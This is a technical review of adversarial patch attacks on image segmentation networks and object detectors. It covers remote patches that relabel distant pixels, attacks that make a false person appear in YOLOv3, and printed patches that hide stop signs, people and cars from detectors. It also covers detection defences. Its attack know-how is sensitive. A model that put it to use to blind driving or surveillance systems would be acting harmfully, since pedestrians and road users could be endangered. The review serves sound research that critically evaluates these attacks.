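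On PASCAL VOC, Nakka and Salzmann tested only PSANet and the FCN, using 250 images. When the attack could perturb 5% of the background, it relabelled 69% of the target pixels in PSANet and 12% in the FCN. PSANet's figure was slightly lower, at 68%, when the attack could perturb 25% of the background, possibly because the total perturbation was larger when it had less space.

Nakka and Salzmann computed each perturbation for one exact image and added it digitally. Even the most sensitive network relabeled fewer than half of the Cityscapes target pixels as background. These results do not fully support their conclusion that a small sticker could essentially make moving objects disappear from a network's output.

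### Changing 1% of the image

Nakka and Salzmann write that networks that use context are vulnerable even when the perturbed region covers less than 1% of the image. The test with selected blocks cannot directly support this, because each Cityscapes block measures 60 × 120 pixels, or 1.4% of the image, and 5% of the static area is about three blocks.

The evidence comes from a universal patch, a rectangle in the centre of the image. The patch was trained on 100 images from each dataset and tested on 400 other images from Cityscapes and 150 from PASCAL VOC. Its pixels could change by up to 76 brightness levels, which made it much more visible than the faint perturbations but more constrained than a printed patch. The goal was to give every pixel in the image a wrong label, no matter which one. The table shows the percentage of pixels whose label changed.

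| Network and dataset | Patch covers 1% | 2.3% | 4% | 9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN, Cityscapes | 2 | 4 | 9 | 18 |
| DRNet, Cityscapes | 3 | 8 | 14 | 28 |
| DANet, Cityscapes | 4 | 10 | 15 | 42 |
| PSPNet, Cityscapes | 3 | 11 | 27 | 83 |
| PSANet, Cityscapes | 37 | 60 | 70 | 90 |
| U-Net, Cityscapes | 26 | 58 | 76 | 90 |
| FCN, PASCAL VOC | 6 | 7 | 10 | 20 |
| PSANet, PASCAL VOC | 4 | 8 | 28 | 56 |

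The 1% patch strongly affected only PSANet and U-Net, and only on Cityscapes. In the other four networks, it changed the labels of at most 4% of pixels, and some of those may have been under the patch. On PASCAL VOC, a patch of the same size affected PSANet slightly less than it affected the FCN. The general claim about 1% patches therefore depends on one network from the main comparison and one from the supplement.

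The larger patches clearly affected pixels far from them. A patch covering 9% of a Cityscapes image changed the labels that PSPNet and PSANet gave to more than 80% of all pixels, so most of the changed pixels must have been outside the patch. But a patch in the centre may also cover the objects it affects, and Nakka and Salzmann note that such an attack is usually not indirect.

### Whether more accurate networks are more sensitive

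Nakka and Salzmann's main conclusion is that more accurate segmentation networks are more sensitive to indirect attacks, because context improves accuracy but also lets a perturbation affect distant pixels. The five networks in the main paper roughly fit this pattern. PSPNet and PSANet are the most accurate of the five and the most sensitive at distances of 100 and 150 pixels. However, DRNet is slightly less accurate than the FCN and more sensitive at every distance.

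U-Net is a much bigger exception. Its mIoU is only 33.7, about half the FCN's, yet at 150 pixels it is as sensitive as PSANet. Poor training may partly explain its fragility, but its results still show that an inaccurate network can be vulnerable to distant perturbations.

Six networks are also too few to separate the effect of accuracy from everything else that differs. DANet has a 101-layer ResNet, DRNet a 22-layer one, and the FCN, PSPNet and PSANet a 50-layer one. The last three make the fairest comparison, because PSANet's developers released all of them and trained the FCN together with PSANet. PSPNet and PSANet, which have added context mechanisms, were far more sensitive to distant perturbations than the FCN, which supports the explanation based on context. Accuracy is a worse guide to sensitivity, since PSPNet scored one point higher than PSANet without an attack, but the 1% patch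 changed only 3% of PSPNet's labels and 37% of PSANet's.

How a network connects distant positions therefore seems to matter more than its accuracy. Arnab and colleagues had found a similar but weaker pattern with whole-image perturbations when they added a context module to Dilated-Net.

### Locating the mislabelled pixels

In an indirect attack, the mislabelled pixels still have their original brightness values, so a search for altered pixels would find the wrong part of the image. Nakka and Salzmann look at the network's internal features instead. For each layer $\ell$ and category $c$, they compute the average feature vector $\mu_c^\ell$ from training images, along with a covariance matrix $\Sigma_\ell$ that describes how the features usually vary. The score at position $j$ is

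$$C(X_j^\ell) = \max_c\ -\left(X_j^\ell-\mu_c^\ell\right)^{\top}\Sigma_\ell^{-1}\left(X_j^\ell-\mu_c^\ell\right)$$

where $X_j^\ell$ is the feature vector at that position. The expression after the minus sign is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which counts a deviation as larger if it runs in a direction in which features rarely vary. A low score means that the features do not resemble those of any category. A simple classifier then combines the scores from several layers and estimates whether the attack has changed the pixel's label.

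They measured the result by AUROC, the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen mislabelled pixel as more suspicious than a randomly chosen unaffected one. Guessing gives 0.5. For perturbations confined to selected blocks, the method scored between 0.82 and 0.94 on four networks. It also scored between 0.87 and 1.00 at detecting whether an image had been attacked. An earlier method that compares the labels of overlapping crops scored no higher than 0.59 on the same task, probably because a local attack leaves most of the image looking normal.

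A score near 0.9 still allows many false alarms. If 10% of pixels are mislabelled, and a detector catches 80% of those but also flags 15% of the others, only about 37% of the flagged pixels are mislabelled. The attacks were also not designed to keep the internal features normal, so the scores do not show how well the method would work against an attacker who knows about it. *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (2022) also marks the parts of the output that a patch may have affected, but uses a verification procedure to do so.

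### Making a chosen object appear somewhere else

Nakka and Salzmann mostly relabeled objects as the background next to them. Mirsky (2023), in *IPatch*, tried to make a chosen category appear at a chosen place, such as a pavement in the middle of a road. Mirsky presents this as the first adversarial patch against segmentation networks and the first patch that can add, change or remove objects remotely. But Nakka and Salzmann posted their universal patch and Saha and colleagues posted the blindness attack in 2019, about two years before IPatch was first posted (Mirsky, 2021).

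To train a patch, the attacker marks a small target region in a mask $m$ and specifies in a pattern $t$ which category should appear there. At each step, the procedure pastes the patch into a batch of photographs at random positions and sizes, runs the network and multiplies its output by $m$, which removes everything outside the target region. It then changes the patch to bring the remaining probabilities closer to $t$. For busy street scenes, the Kullback–Leibler divergence was the best measure of the difference between the two. The pattern can have any outline. In one demonstration, a network labelled a region in the shape of a conference logo on a slice of bread as a tree.

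Training often failed when the patch could appear anywhere from the start. Mirsky therefore began with a small range of positions and widened it by one pixel at a time. In a test with 70,000 street images, a patch trained this way to make the model predict a tree in the centre performed much better than one trained on the full range from the beginning.

Most of the experiments used CamVid, a set of 480 × 360 pixel street scenes filmed from a car. An attack counted as successful if the network gave the chosen label to at least 80% of the target region, and Mirsky left out images in which the region already had that label. The main result is an average success rate of up to 93% over four categories, depending on the network. The network comparison used ten images per category and a separate patch for each image, so each network's average comes from about 40 attacks at most.

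Among patches trained to work on many images, the one for "tree" succeeded in 98% of cases on unseen scenes and the one for "building" in 25%, while the one for "car" did not generalize in the same way. Patches fitted to single images had succeeded in about 50% of cases for trees and 65% for buildings. The many-image patch's much higher success rate for trees suggests that the single-image patches, each trained for only three minutes, were far from optimal.

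### Distance and pixel values in IPatch

Mirsky also moved the patch away from a target in the centre of the image. The attack remained highly effective for all categories up to about 62% of the maximum distance, after which its effectiveness dropped sharply for trees and sky. This test used 20 images and moved the patch towards the bottom right corner, so its surroundings changed along with its distance. Mirsky attributes the drop to the new surroundings having fewer features related to trees or sky. A patch fitted to one image had to be about 60 to 75 pixels wide to fool the network, and at 100 pixels nearly every attack succeeded. A square patch 100 pixels wide covers almost 6% of a CamVid image, about the same share as the full-size patch used against YOLOv2.

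A major limitation of these results, mentioned in the journal abstract but not the 2021 one, is that Mirsky never clipped the patches to valid pixel values. DPatch lost most of its effect when Lee and Kolter trained it with clipping. The 93% figure therefore shows how strongly a small region can influence distant labels when its input values have no limit. It does not estimate what a sticker could do, although Mirsky describes the attack as a tangible threat. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) includes IPatch in its survey of physical attacks, but all of Mirsky's tests were digital.

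PSPNet was the least vulnerable architecture in Mirsky's comparison, but Nakka and Salzmann found it among the most vulnerable on Cityscapes. The results do not necessarily conflict, because Nakka and Salzmann extended the nearest background over an object, while Mirsky often had to create an isolated object in the wrong surroundings. Mirsky observed that a patch can enlarge something already in the scene more easily than it can create something new. The feature networks, datasets and limits on pixel values also differed, so the ranking of architectures may depend heavily on the attack.

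Patches trained on one network also had some effect on others. Mirsky's introduction gives a success rate of up to 25.3%, but the results section gives 11% to 37%. Mirsky argues that a car's camera records at least 30 frames per second, so the attack would probably succeed while the car drives past. This would follow if each frame were an independent attempt, but consecutive frames look almost the same, so a patch that fails in one will probably fail in the next.

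### A false person in YOLOv3

Mirsky used the same method to make YOLOv3 report a person standing in the middle of the road. YOLOv3 produces several grids of different coarseness, and the coarsest detects large objects. The attack targeted one cell near the bottom centre of that grid and raised the product of the cell's objectness and its probability for "person". Mirsky trained the patch for three days on 30,000 street images, always placing it in the bottom right quarter of each image.

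The attack succeeded in 85% of cases with patches 60 to 70 pixels wide and in 80% with patches 50 to 60 pixels wide. Changing objectness was easier than changing the category, which fits Saha and colleagues' finding that a patch can suppress objectness from a distance. The two finer grids, which detect smaller objects, were much harder to attack. Li and colleagues had found that background perturbations disrupted the detection of small objects most, but their patches started very close to those objects. Mirsky's patch had to act across a larger part of the image.

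Mirsky explains remote patches by context. A boat is more likely near water, so a patch that imitates the features of water could raise the probability of a boat elsewhere in the image. The segmentation results fit this explanation, because the patches did not work on a blank image. But the patches against YOLOv3 did work on a blank image, and Mirsky could not explain why. A blank image has no road or other scenery that would make a person more likely, so the patch must have supplied the whole signal. The YOLOv3 patch was also unclipped, and its extreme input values may have been enough.

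### Patches against segmentation for driving

Tests closer to real driving have given weaker results. Nesti and colleagues evaluated patches against segmentation networks in CARLA, a driving simulator, and in the real world. *Towards Robust Semantic Segmentation against Patch-based Attack via Attention Refinement* (2024) describes their method as extending expectation over transformation to segmentation. The group also developed an attack for specific driving scenes. According to *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (2022), the patches lowered accuracy but did not easily corrupt the networks, in contrast to other studies' findings for classification and detection.

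This contrast with IPatch is plausible. A printed patch has to use valid colours and keep working as the camera moves. Mirsky's patches met only part of the second requirement, because their positions and sizes were varied at random. Mirsky also needed to change the labels in a region of about 20 × 20 pixels, whereas a patch meant to lower accuracy over a whole street scene has to change them across a large part of the image.

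*Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) includes a picture in which a patch trained on Cityscapes makes PIDNet-L, a newer network built for real-time use, mislabel pixels the patch does not cover. A single picture cannot show how often the effect spreads beyond the patch or how far it reaches. *OmniPatch* (2026) is an attempt to make one universal patch that works against both convolutional networks and vision transformers, a newer design that relates different parts of an image through attention. With such a patch, an attacker would not need to know which kind of network a car uses.

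## Why a change in one place alters predictions elsewhere

A patch in the corner of an image can affect only the outputs whose receptive fields include it, and anyone who knows the network's filter sizes can calculate how far those fields extend.

### How a receptive field grows

*Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) derives the calculation and provides software for it. Let $r_l$ be the width in pixels of the region that can influence one position in layer $l$, let $k_l$ be the width of the layer's filters, and let $s_l$ be the stride, the number of positions by which the filter moves between neighbouring outputs. Then

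$$r_l = r_{l-1} + (k_l - 1)\,j_{l-1}, \qquad j_l = j_{l-1}\,s_l$$

with $r_0 = j_0 = 1$. The accumulated stride $j$ is the distance in image pixels between neighbouring positions in a layer. After two layers that each halve the resolution, neighbouring positions lie 4 pixels apart, so a 3 × 3 filter there widens the receptive field by 2 × 4 = 8 pixels. The same filter in the first layer would add only 2.

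YOLOv2's feature network, for example, has 19 convolutional layers, with 1 × 1 filters between the 3 × 3 ones, and five max-pooling layers, according to *A Comprehensive Review of YOLO Architectures in Computer Vision* (2023). Each max-pooling layer halves the resolution by keeping the largest value in each 2 × 2 square. For detection, Redmon and Farhadi replaced the last convolutional layer with three 3 × 3 layers and a final 1 × 1 layer. The 1 × 1 layers don't enlarge the receptive field because $k - 1$ is zero.

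| Block | Accumulated stride | 3 × 3 layers | Width after these layers | Width after pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 26 | 30 |
| 4 | 8 | 2 | 62 | 70 |
| 5 | 16 | 3 | 166 | 182 |
| 6, with the detection layers | 32 | 6 | 566 | No pooling |

The last six 3 × 3 layers contribute 384 of the receptive field's 566 pixels, which is why replacing the late filters with 1 × 1 filters shrank the field so much. The same rule gives 228 pixels for the proposal stage of the VGG version of Faster R-CNN, matching the figure Ren and colleagues report.

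Saha and colleagues write that YOLOv2's final receptive fields span the whole image. In a 416 × 416 image, this is strictly true only for the central 5 × 5 cells of the 13 × 13 grid. Outputs in the last column are centred 400 pixels from the left edge and their receptive fields start at pixel 117, while the corner patch ends at pixel 105. The patch therefore cannot affect the 25 cells in the last column and last row, but it can affect the other 144.

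### Influence concentrates near the centre

A pixel inside the receptive field may still have very little influence, because far fewer paths lead to the output from the edge of the field than from its centre. For example, three layers of 3 × 3 filters have a receptive field of 7 × 7 pixels. Along one dimension, the seven pixels have 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1 paths to the output. In two dimensions these numbers multiply, so the central pixel has 49 paths and a corner pixel has one. With ten layers, the central pixel has about 80 million times as many paths as a corner pixel.

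Luo, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured a pixel's influence by the derivative of the output with respect to that pixel. They proved that in simple networks the influence approaches a Gaussian (bell-shaped) curve around the centre. If all weights are equal, $n$ layers with filters of width $k$ give it a standard deviation of

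$$\sqrt{\frac{n(k^2-1)}{12}}$$

With 3 × 3 filters, this is 2.6 pixels for 10 layers and 5.2 pixels for 40 layers. The receptive field itself extends 10 pixels to each side in the shallower network and 40 in the deeper one. Four times as many layers therefore quadruple the reach but only double the width of the area with real influence. Luo and colleagues call that area the effective receptive field. (The term is not uniform. *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons* (2017) uses it for every pixel that can possibly influence an output.)

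The proof assumes conditions that trained networks do not meet, such as identical weights in every layer, so Luo and colleagues also measured real networks. They trained a segmentation network on CamVid. Its receptive field was 505 × 505 pixels, but its effective receptive field was about 100 pixels across before training and about 150 afterwards. They also found that reducing the resolution between layers widens the effective receptive field, while skip connections, which let features bypass some layers, shrink it.

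These results imply that an attack should weaken quickly with distance, long before the patch leaves the receptive field. On a Gaussian curve, if a pixel at some distance has 5% of the central pixel's influence, a pixel twice as far away has about six millionths of the central pixel's influence. Li and colleagues found that their background perturbations weakened steadily with distance, and a gap of 50 pixels almost completely protected the plain FCN that Nakka and Salzmann tested. PSANet remained vulnerable at 150 pixels, but it links distant positions directly, so the Gaussian result does not apply to it.

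The corner patch against YOLOv2 fits the prediction less well. In KITTI street scenes, people and cars are usually near the ground while the patch is at the top left, yet universal patches reduced the AP for cars from 59.0 to 31.8 and for people from 51.7 to 34.2. YOLOv2 reduces the resolution in five steps, which should widen its effective receptive field, but Luo and colleagues did not measure the field in that network.

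Another reason is that a patch can combine many weak influences. A patch of 100 × 100 pixels has 30,000 colour values. Suppose that raising any one of them from 0 to 1 would move a category's raw score by only 0.0001, up for some values and down for others. If the patch changes each value by 0.5 in a random direction, the effects mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by about 0.009. If the attacker chooses every direction to lower the score, it drops by 1.5, enough to reduce a probability of 0.80 to 0.47. Real networks are not linear, but the example shows how a computed pattern can succeed where noise of the same strength has almost no effect.

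### Ordinary objects that change other detections

Distant effects also occur without an attacker. In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) cut objects out of COCO photographs and pasted them into others without optimising any pixels. In their best-known example, they moved an elephant around a living room and ran a version of Faster R-CNN on each image. The detector often missed the elephant and once labelled it a chair. At some positions it also stopped detecting a cup or a book that the elephant did not touch, or relabelled a chair as a couch.

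To measure how common this is, they moved a pasted object across each of 29 images in 5-pixel steps. At every position they matched the new boxes with the original boxes of the same category. The score is the sum of the matched pairs' IoUs divided by the larger of two counts, the number of original boxes and the number of new boxes minus one for the pasted object. A score of 1 means nothing else changed. The table shows the percentage of positions at which the score fell below each threshold.

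| Positions included | Below 0.3 | Below 0.5 | Below 0.7 | Below 0.95 | Below 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10.3 | 20.6 | 31.3 | 53.7 | 75.6 |
| At most 20% of any original box covered | 3.1 | 6.7 | 8.2 | 22.6 | 51.3 |
| No original box covered | 2.4 | 4.5 | 4.95 | 9 | 22.4 |

Most of the disturbance came from covering other objects. At a threshold of 0.5, the share of disturbed positions fell from 20.6% to 4.5% when the pasted object covered nothing. Results at the stricter thresholds are weaker evidence of a distant effect, because the score also falls if the detector draws two boxes on the pasted object. If four original objects are all detected exactly as before, the second box alone lowers the score to 0.8. Rosenfeld and colleagues did not record distances, so an uncovered object may have been right beside the pasted one.

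These changes are compatible with Saha and colleagues' finding that an ordinary out-of-context patch barely affects YOLOv2's mean score. An effect at one position in twenty could easily disappear in an average, especially if some detections improve. Their patch also stayed in one corner, so the test may have missed the positions where a patch has an effect.

Rosenfeld and colleagues also examined an image in which YOLOv3 had labelled a partly hidden cat a zebra. Setting all pixels outside the box to zero did not correct the label, but also zeroing the pixels inside the box that did not belong to the cat changed it to "cat". When they then filled the area outside the box with random noise, the label became "dog". Noise contains no scenery, so this change cannot depend on what usually surrounds a dog. However, this was a single image, and the noise filled the whole area outside the box rather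 than a small patch.

They suspect that most of their results have one root cause, which they call feature interference, in which the features a detector uses for an object also contain information from other pixels. On this view, the use of context is a special case of this mixing.

### Masking and removing surrounding objects

Nemes and Jordan (2018), in *Analysing object detectors from the perspective of co-occurring object categories*, covered objects already in the scene instead of pasting in new ones. For each of COCO's 80 categories, they painted every object of that category grey in 5,000 images and measured how well Faster R-CNN and YOLOv2 still detected the other categories. The table shows what percentage of its original AP each category kept.

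| Category detected | Category painted grey | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snowboard | Person | 34.8 | 60.0 |
| Toothbrush | Person | 48.6 | 22.1 |
| Knife | Dining table | 76.6 | 62.7 |
| Baseball bat | Person | 75.6 | 70.2 |
| Bus | Car | 97.3 | 96.6 |
| Aeroplane | Truck | 98.9 | 99.2 |
| Cat | Bed | 101.1 | 102.6 |

Both detectors relied heavily on other objects for roughly the same categories, which suggests that this reliance comes from the photographs rather than from either detector's design. The objects in most of these categories are small or hard to identify from their own pixels. The detectors hardly relied on other objects for categories they detected easily, such as buses and cats. YOLOv2's AP for toothbrushes was only 0.06 to begin with, so its figure of 22.1% is unreliable.

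Painting an object grey leaves its outline visible, and Faster R-CNN kept 57.5% of its AP for stop signs even when the signs were grey. A grey person probably still provides some context, so the test may understate how much the detectors use context. It also provides little evidence about the effect of distant context, because people usually hold toothbrushes and stand on snowboards.

For the segmentation study *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018) removed whole objects from images and used another network to fill the gaps with plausible background. They ran UperNet, a segmentation network, on each image before and after the removal, and counted how often a category's IoU changed by more than a set threshold. Removing a car affected segmentation of the road in 21% of images and of the sidewalk in 22%. Removing a plant affected segmentation of the pot in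 50%, which is more understandable because an empty pot looks like a bin. Most other pairs of categories showed no such dependence. Shetty and colleagues take this as a sign that the filled-in pixels did not cause the changes, since artefacts would have affected every category.

Unedited photographs showed a similar pattern. UperNet's IoU for sidewalks was 0.67 in images with cars and 0.40 in images without them. Streets without cars may differ in other ways, but training on images with objects removed raised the IoU in images without cars to 0.46 and left it almost unchanged, at 0.65, in images with cars. After this training, context changes affected road segmentation in at most 9% of images and sidewalk segmentation in at most 14%.

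Detectors and segmentation networks therefore do use context in ordinary images. It is less clear whether adversarial patches work the same way.

### Three possible explanations

One explanation is learned context. A detector learns to associate trains with rails and boats with water because this helps it detect them in its training photographs, so its score for a train depends partly on features far from the train. A patch can imitate scenery in which trains never appear, and optimisation can make that signal much stronger than any real object would. On this account, an ordinary object in the corner of the image doesn't disrupt detection because its signal is too weak.

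Training rewards correct answers on photographs but does not specifically remove connections between distant pixels and an output, so the network can keep many sensitivities that photographs almost never trigger. The attacker's optimisation finds a pattern that triggers many of them at once. This can work even if the pattern resembles nothing and the connections never helped the detector recognise an object.

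Faster R-CNN passes only its few hundred highest-scoring proposals to the second stage, so proposals compete for places. A patch that attracts enough high-scoring proposals could push those around a real object off the list without changing their scores. Li and colleagues designed their attack partly to rank false boxes above correct ones.

### Evidence for and against learned context

The experiments with ordinary images show that models depend on context even without an attack. Learned context would also explain why the universal patches were most effective against categories with typical surroundings, such as aeroplanes and trains, and why Mirsky's segmentation patches failed on a blank image.

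Training on out-of-context objects weakened the attack, most clearly for aeroplanes, which also supports this explanation. The retrained detector found aeroplanes in unattacked images as well as the standard one did (79.9 AP compared with 79.3), but the patch lowered its AP by only 9 points instead of 50. Each figure comes from just 68 images, but the result suggests that YOLOv2 could detect aeroplanes without relying on whatever the patch exploited.

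But this training may also have weakened connections that have nothing to do with scenery. A detector trained on thousands of images with a foreign object pasted into them is trained to ignore irrelevant pixels of every kind. The path explanation would also predict less sensitivity to distant pixels.

The control experiments are evidence against the learned-context explanation, because even a real out-of-context object in the corner left YOLOv2's score almost unchanged. Real objects may be weak signals, but that possibility makes the explanation hard to test unless someone specifies which features the patch imitates.

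In Nemes and Jordan's masking test, YOLOv2 detected aeroplanes, trains and cats almost equally well whichever other category was masked in grey. Yet in a separate test, universal patches lowered the scores for these three categories by 36 to 50 points. The patches are therefore unlikely to work mainly by imitating or cancelling other objects. They could still imitate sky or rails, which are not among COCO's 80 categories and so stayed visible in every masked image. The two tests also used different photographs and image sizes.

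### Evidence for and against the other explanations

If a patch can alter a distant prediction through any path in the network, noise and ordinary objects should have little effect because their influences mostly cancel, which matches the controls. The same assumption would also explain why Mirsky's YOLOv3 patch worked on a blank image, although the patch's pixel values were unrestricted.

When Saha and colleagues applied a mild blur to images with universal patches, the mean score rose from 56.24 to 71.53. Sky or water would still be recognisable after such a blur, so the original patches seem to have relied on fine patterns rather than a resemblance to scenery. However, fine detail is not essential, since a patch trained with the blur in place reduced the score to 53.25.

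The path explanation alone does not predict which categories are most affected, but learned context may help to. When an object's surroundings reliably indicate its category, training may strengthen the connections from distant pixels, which an attacker can then exploit with meaningless patterns. The two explanations together fit the evidence on YOLOv2 better than either does alone, although nobody has tested the combination directly.

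Competition between detections is a poor explanation for YOLOv2, because the network scores its boxes separately and non-maximum suppression acts only between boxes that overlap. A false bird in the corner therefore cannot directly remove a real bird on the other side of the image. Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that a chain reaction could, with the loss of one box releasing a second that suppresses a third. But each step needs overlapping boxes, so a chain is unlikely to cross an empty stretch of sky.

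The blindness attack failed on the detector with small late filters, where the patch could no longer reach the object's output. This is further evidence for the learned context and path explanations, which both require that reach. Competition does not require it, since a patch can attract boxes to itself without affecting the rest of the image. But the blindness attack was not designed to create false boxes, so its failure does not rule out competition for patches that are, such as DPatch.

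Competition may partly explain the effect in Faster R-CNN. Li and colleagues' loss for false boxes lowered the detector's mAP even when used alone, and some of that drop could come from proposals that fell off the list. The two losses aimed at the boxes of real objects lowered mAP further in all five versions, so the detector is also vulnerable without competition. Attention layers in newer detectors could introduce another form of competition, because positions in those layers share a fixed total weight.

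### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The most direct test would use two training sets made from the same cut-out objects and backgrounds. In one set, boats would usually appear on water and trains on rails. In the other, every category would appear equally often on every background. Pasting would leave the same unnatural edges in both sets, which removes a weakness of the comparison by Saha and colleagues, whose standard detector had trained on unedited photographs. A researcher would train the same architecture on each set and compute new universal patches against each detector. If the patches exploit learned context, they should work on the first detector and largely fail on the second. If they need only some path through the network from the patch to the distant prediction, they should do similar damage to both.

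Another test takes less compute because it needs no retraining. For each category, a researcher would replace the background around objects, leaving the objects themselves uncovered, and compare the drop in the detector's AP with the drop caused by that category's universal patch. A close match across the 20 PASCAL VOC categories would favour learned context as the explanation, particularly if it held for objects of similar size.

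In Faster R-CNN, competition between proposals is easy to isolate. A researcher can save the proposals from the original image and give them to the second stage with the features of the attacked image. If the missing objects return, the patch had either pushed their proposals off the list or moved them. Running the attacked image again without a limit on the number of proposals separates the two cases, because only objects whose proposals were pushed off the list should reappear.

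## Tests with printed patches and cameras

In a digital test, the detector receives the pixel values that the attack computed. When a patch is printed and filmed, the printer, the lighting and the camera each change those values before they reach the detector. Researchers have filmed many printed patches, but nearly all were on the target object, so these tests provide much less evidence about patches placed at a distance from it.

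### What changes between the file and the camera

A printer cannot produce every colour that an image file may contain, and the colours it does produce look different again in a photograph. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, reduced this problem by penalising unprintable colours while they computed a perturbation. Zolfi, Kravchik and colleagues, in *The Translucent Patch*, write such a penalty as

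$$\ell_{nps} = \sum_{c \in P}\ \min_{c' \in C}\ |c - c'|$$

where $P$ holds the patch's colours and $C$ the colours that a printer can reproduce. Each colour adds its distance from the nearest printable one, so a fully printable patch incurs no penalty.

A patch covers fewer pixels the farther it is from the camera. If a camera has a 60-degree field of view and records 1,280 pixels across, a patch 24 cm wide covers 177 pixels across at 1.5 metres but only 13 at 20 metres. If the detector then shrinks the image to 416 pixels across, the more distant patch covers about 4. Fine patterns disappear well before a patch gets that small, and the universal patches of Saha and colleagues lost most of their effect under a mild blur.

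Coarser patterns survive being printed and photographed better. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) penalised differences between neighbouring pixels and tested the patches digitally. Without the penalty, the patches reduced the detector's objectness score for cars by 33% on average. A moderate penalty increased the reduction to about 80%, but the heaviest penalty gave only 47% because it smoothed the patch almost to a single colour.

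A flat patch turned 60 degrees away from the camera appears half as wide, and shadows or glare shift its colours. An attacker can train the patch for these changes with expectation over transformation, but this usually requires a larger perturbation.

A patch on the target has an advantage because patch and target shrink, turn and move through the picture together. As a car approaches, a roadside poster and a pedestrian farther down the road grow in the picture at different rates and drift across it at different speeds. An attacker who wants the poster to hide the pedestrian from the detector therefore has to prepare for many more combinations of size and position.

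### Altered stop signs

The first physical attacks on detectors failed. Evtimov and colleagues had produced stop signs that fooled a classifier given images already cropped to the sign. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) tested these signs on YOLO and Faster R-CNN in their standard configurations, and the signs fooled neither detector. The paper suggests that having to find a bounding box protects detectors. A detector cannot place the box very accurately, so a pattern would have to work under many shifts of the box as well as at many scales, angles and light levels.

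*NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) tested printed signs by attaching them to a real stop sign and driving towards it several times. The detector rarely misclassified the adversarially altered prints. It detected all the prints, altered or not, only at closer range than a real sign. Printing a sign on paper therefore makes it harder to detect even without an adversarial pattern, and researchers who don't also test an unaltered print would wrongly attribute some missed detections to the pattern.

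Eykholt and colleagues succeeded a year later by attacking the detector itself. YOLOv2, at the resolution they used, outputs 1,805 boxes per image (five for each cell of a 19 × 19 grid). Their loss is the highest stop-sign probability in any of these boxes:

$$J_d(x, y) = \max_{s \in S^2,\ b \in B} P\left(s, b, y, f_\theta(x)\right)$$

Here $s$ is a grid cell, $b$ a box within it and $y$ the category "stop sign". Once the maximum falls below the detection threshold, the detector outputs no box for the sign. Eykholt and colleagues computed the perturbation over scenes with varied sign perspective, size and position. They filmed two versions, a poster that covered the whole sign and a pair of sticker bars. The table shows the percentage of video frames in which each detector missed the sign.

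| Perturbation | Detector | Laboratory | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster | YOLOv2 | 85.6 | 72.5 |
| Stickers | YOLOv2 | 85.0 | 63.5 |
| Poster | Faster R-CNN | 85.9 | 40.2 |

The poster worked equally well on both detectors in the laboratory, although Eykholt and colleagues had computed it only for YOLOv2. Outdoors, its success rate fell by 13 percentage points against YOLOv2 and 46 against Faster R-CNN. A perturbation may be less robust to worse conditions when it is used against a network it was not computed for. The attacks worked at distances of up to 30 feet (9 metres), and Eykholt and colleagues left tests with moving vehicles to later work. In a preliminary experiment, they also made a detector report stop signs where there were only stickers.

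In the same year, Chen and colleagues attacked Faster R-CNN directly with ShapeShifter, which Eykholt and colleagues describe as replacing the road sign with an adversarial poster. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2023) describes another early attack that was tested on videos of stop signs filmed from a car and worked only with large, visible changes to the sign. All of these attacks changed the appearance of the sign itself.

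### Patches on people and cars

Thys and colleagues (2019) tested a patch on people rather than flat signs. A person carrying the patch, printed on a small cardboard plate, evaded YOLOv2. Hoory, Shapira and colleagues, who mainly studied viewing angle in *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models*, say that Thys and colleagues did not measure how the angle affected the patch's success.

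Hoory and colleagues mounted flat screens on a car and showed a different patch for each camera position. YOLOv2 failed to detect the car as a car in up to 90% of frames over a wide range of angles, and in up to 71% with the patches on another model of car. These figures include frames in which the detector labeled the car as something else, such as "bus" or "truck". To exclude such harmless errors, they also trained patches to make the detector choose an unrelated label, and these succeeded in up to 72% of frames. They switched the patches by hand, but a real attacker would need a system that locates the camera. The screens also reflect sunlight, which washes out the pattern.

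More recently, Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026) had volunteers wear a printed 24 × 24 cm patch for *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*. The researchers filmed them at distances of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres and at angles of −30, 0 and 30 degrees, with 20 runs for each of the nine combinations. The patch worked best from the front and at 1 to 1.5 metres. They call its effect at 30 degrees "acceptable", which is a weaker claim than their statement that the detection system "completely fails" when someone wears the patch.

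Yan and colleagues describe 1.5 metres as far range for surveillance, but many surveillance cameras are much farther from the people they film. Twenty runs also leave a wide margin of error. If a patch succeeds in 16 of them, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 92%, so small differences between the nine settings could be due to chance.

### When the detector misses an object in only some frames

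The percentage of missed frames does not show how the misses are spread over time. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 70 of 100 frames, filmed at 30 frames per second. If it finds the pedestrian in every third or fourth frame, a system that keeps detected objects in memory for a fraction of a second may never lose track of the pedestrian. If all 70 misses come in a row, the pedestrian is absent from the output for 2.3 seconds. The figures of 72.5% and 40.2% for stop signs outdoors could come from either scattered or consecutive misses.

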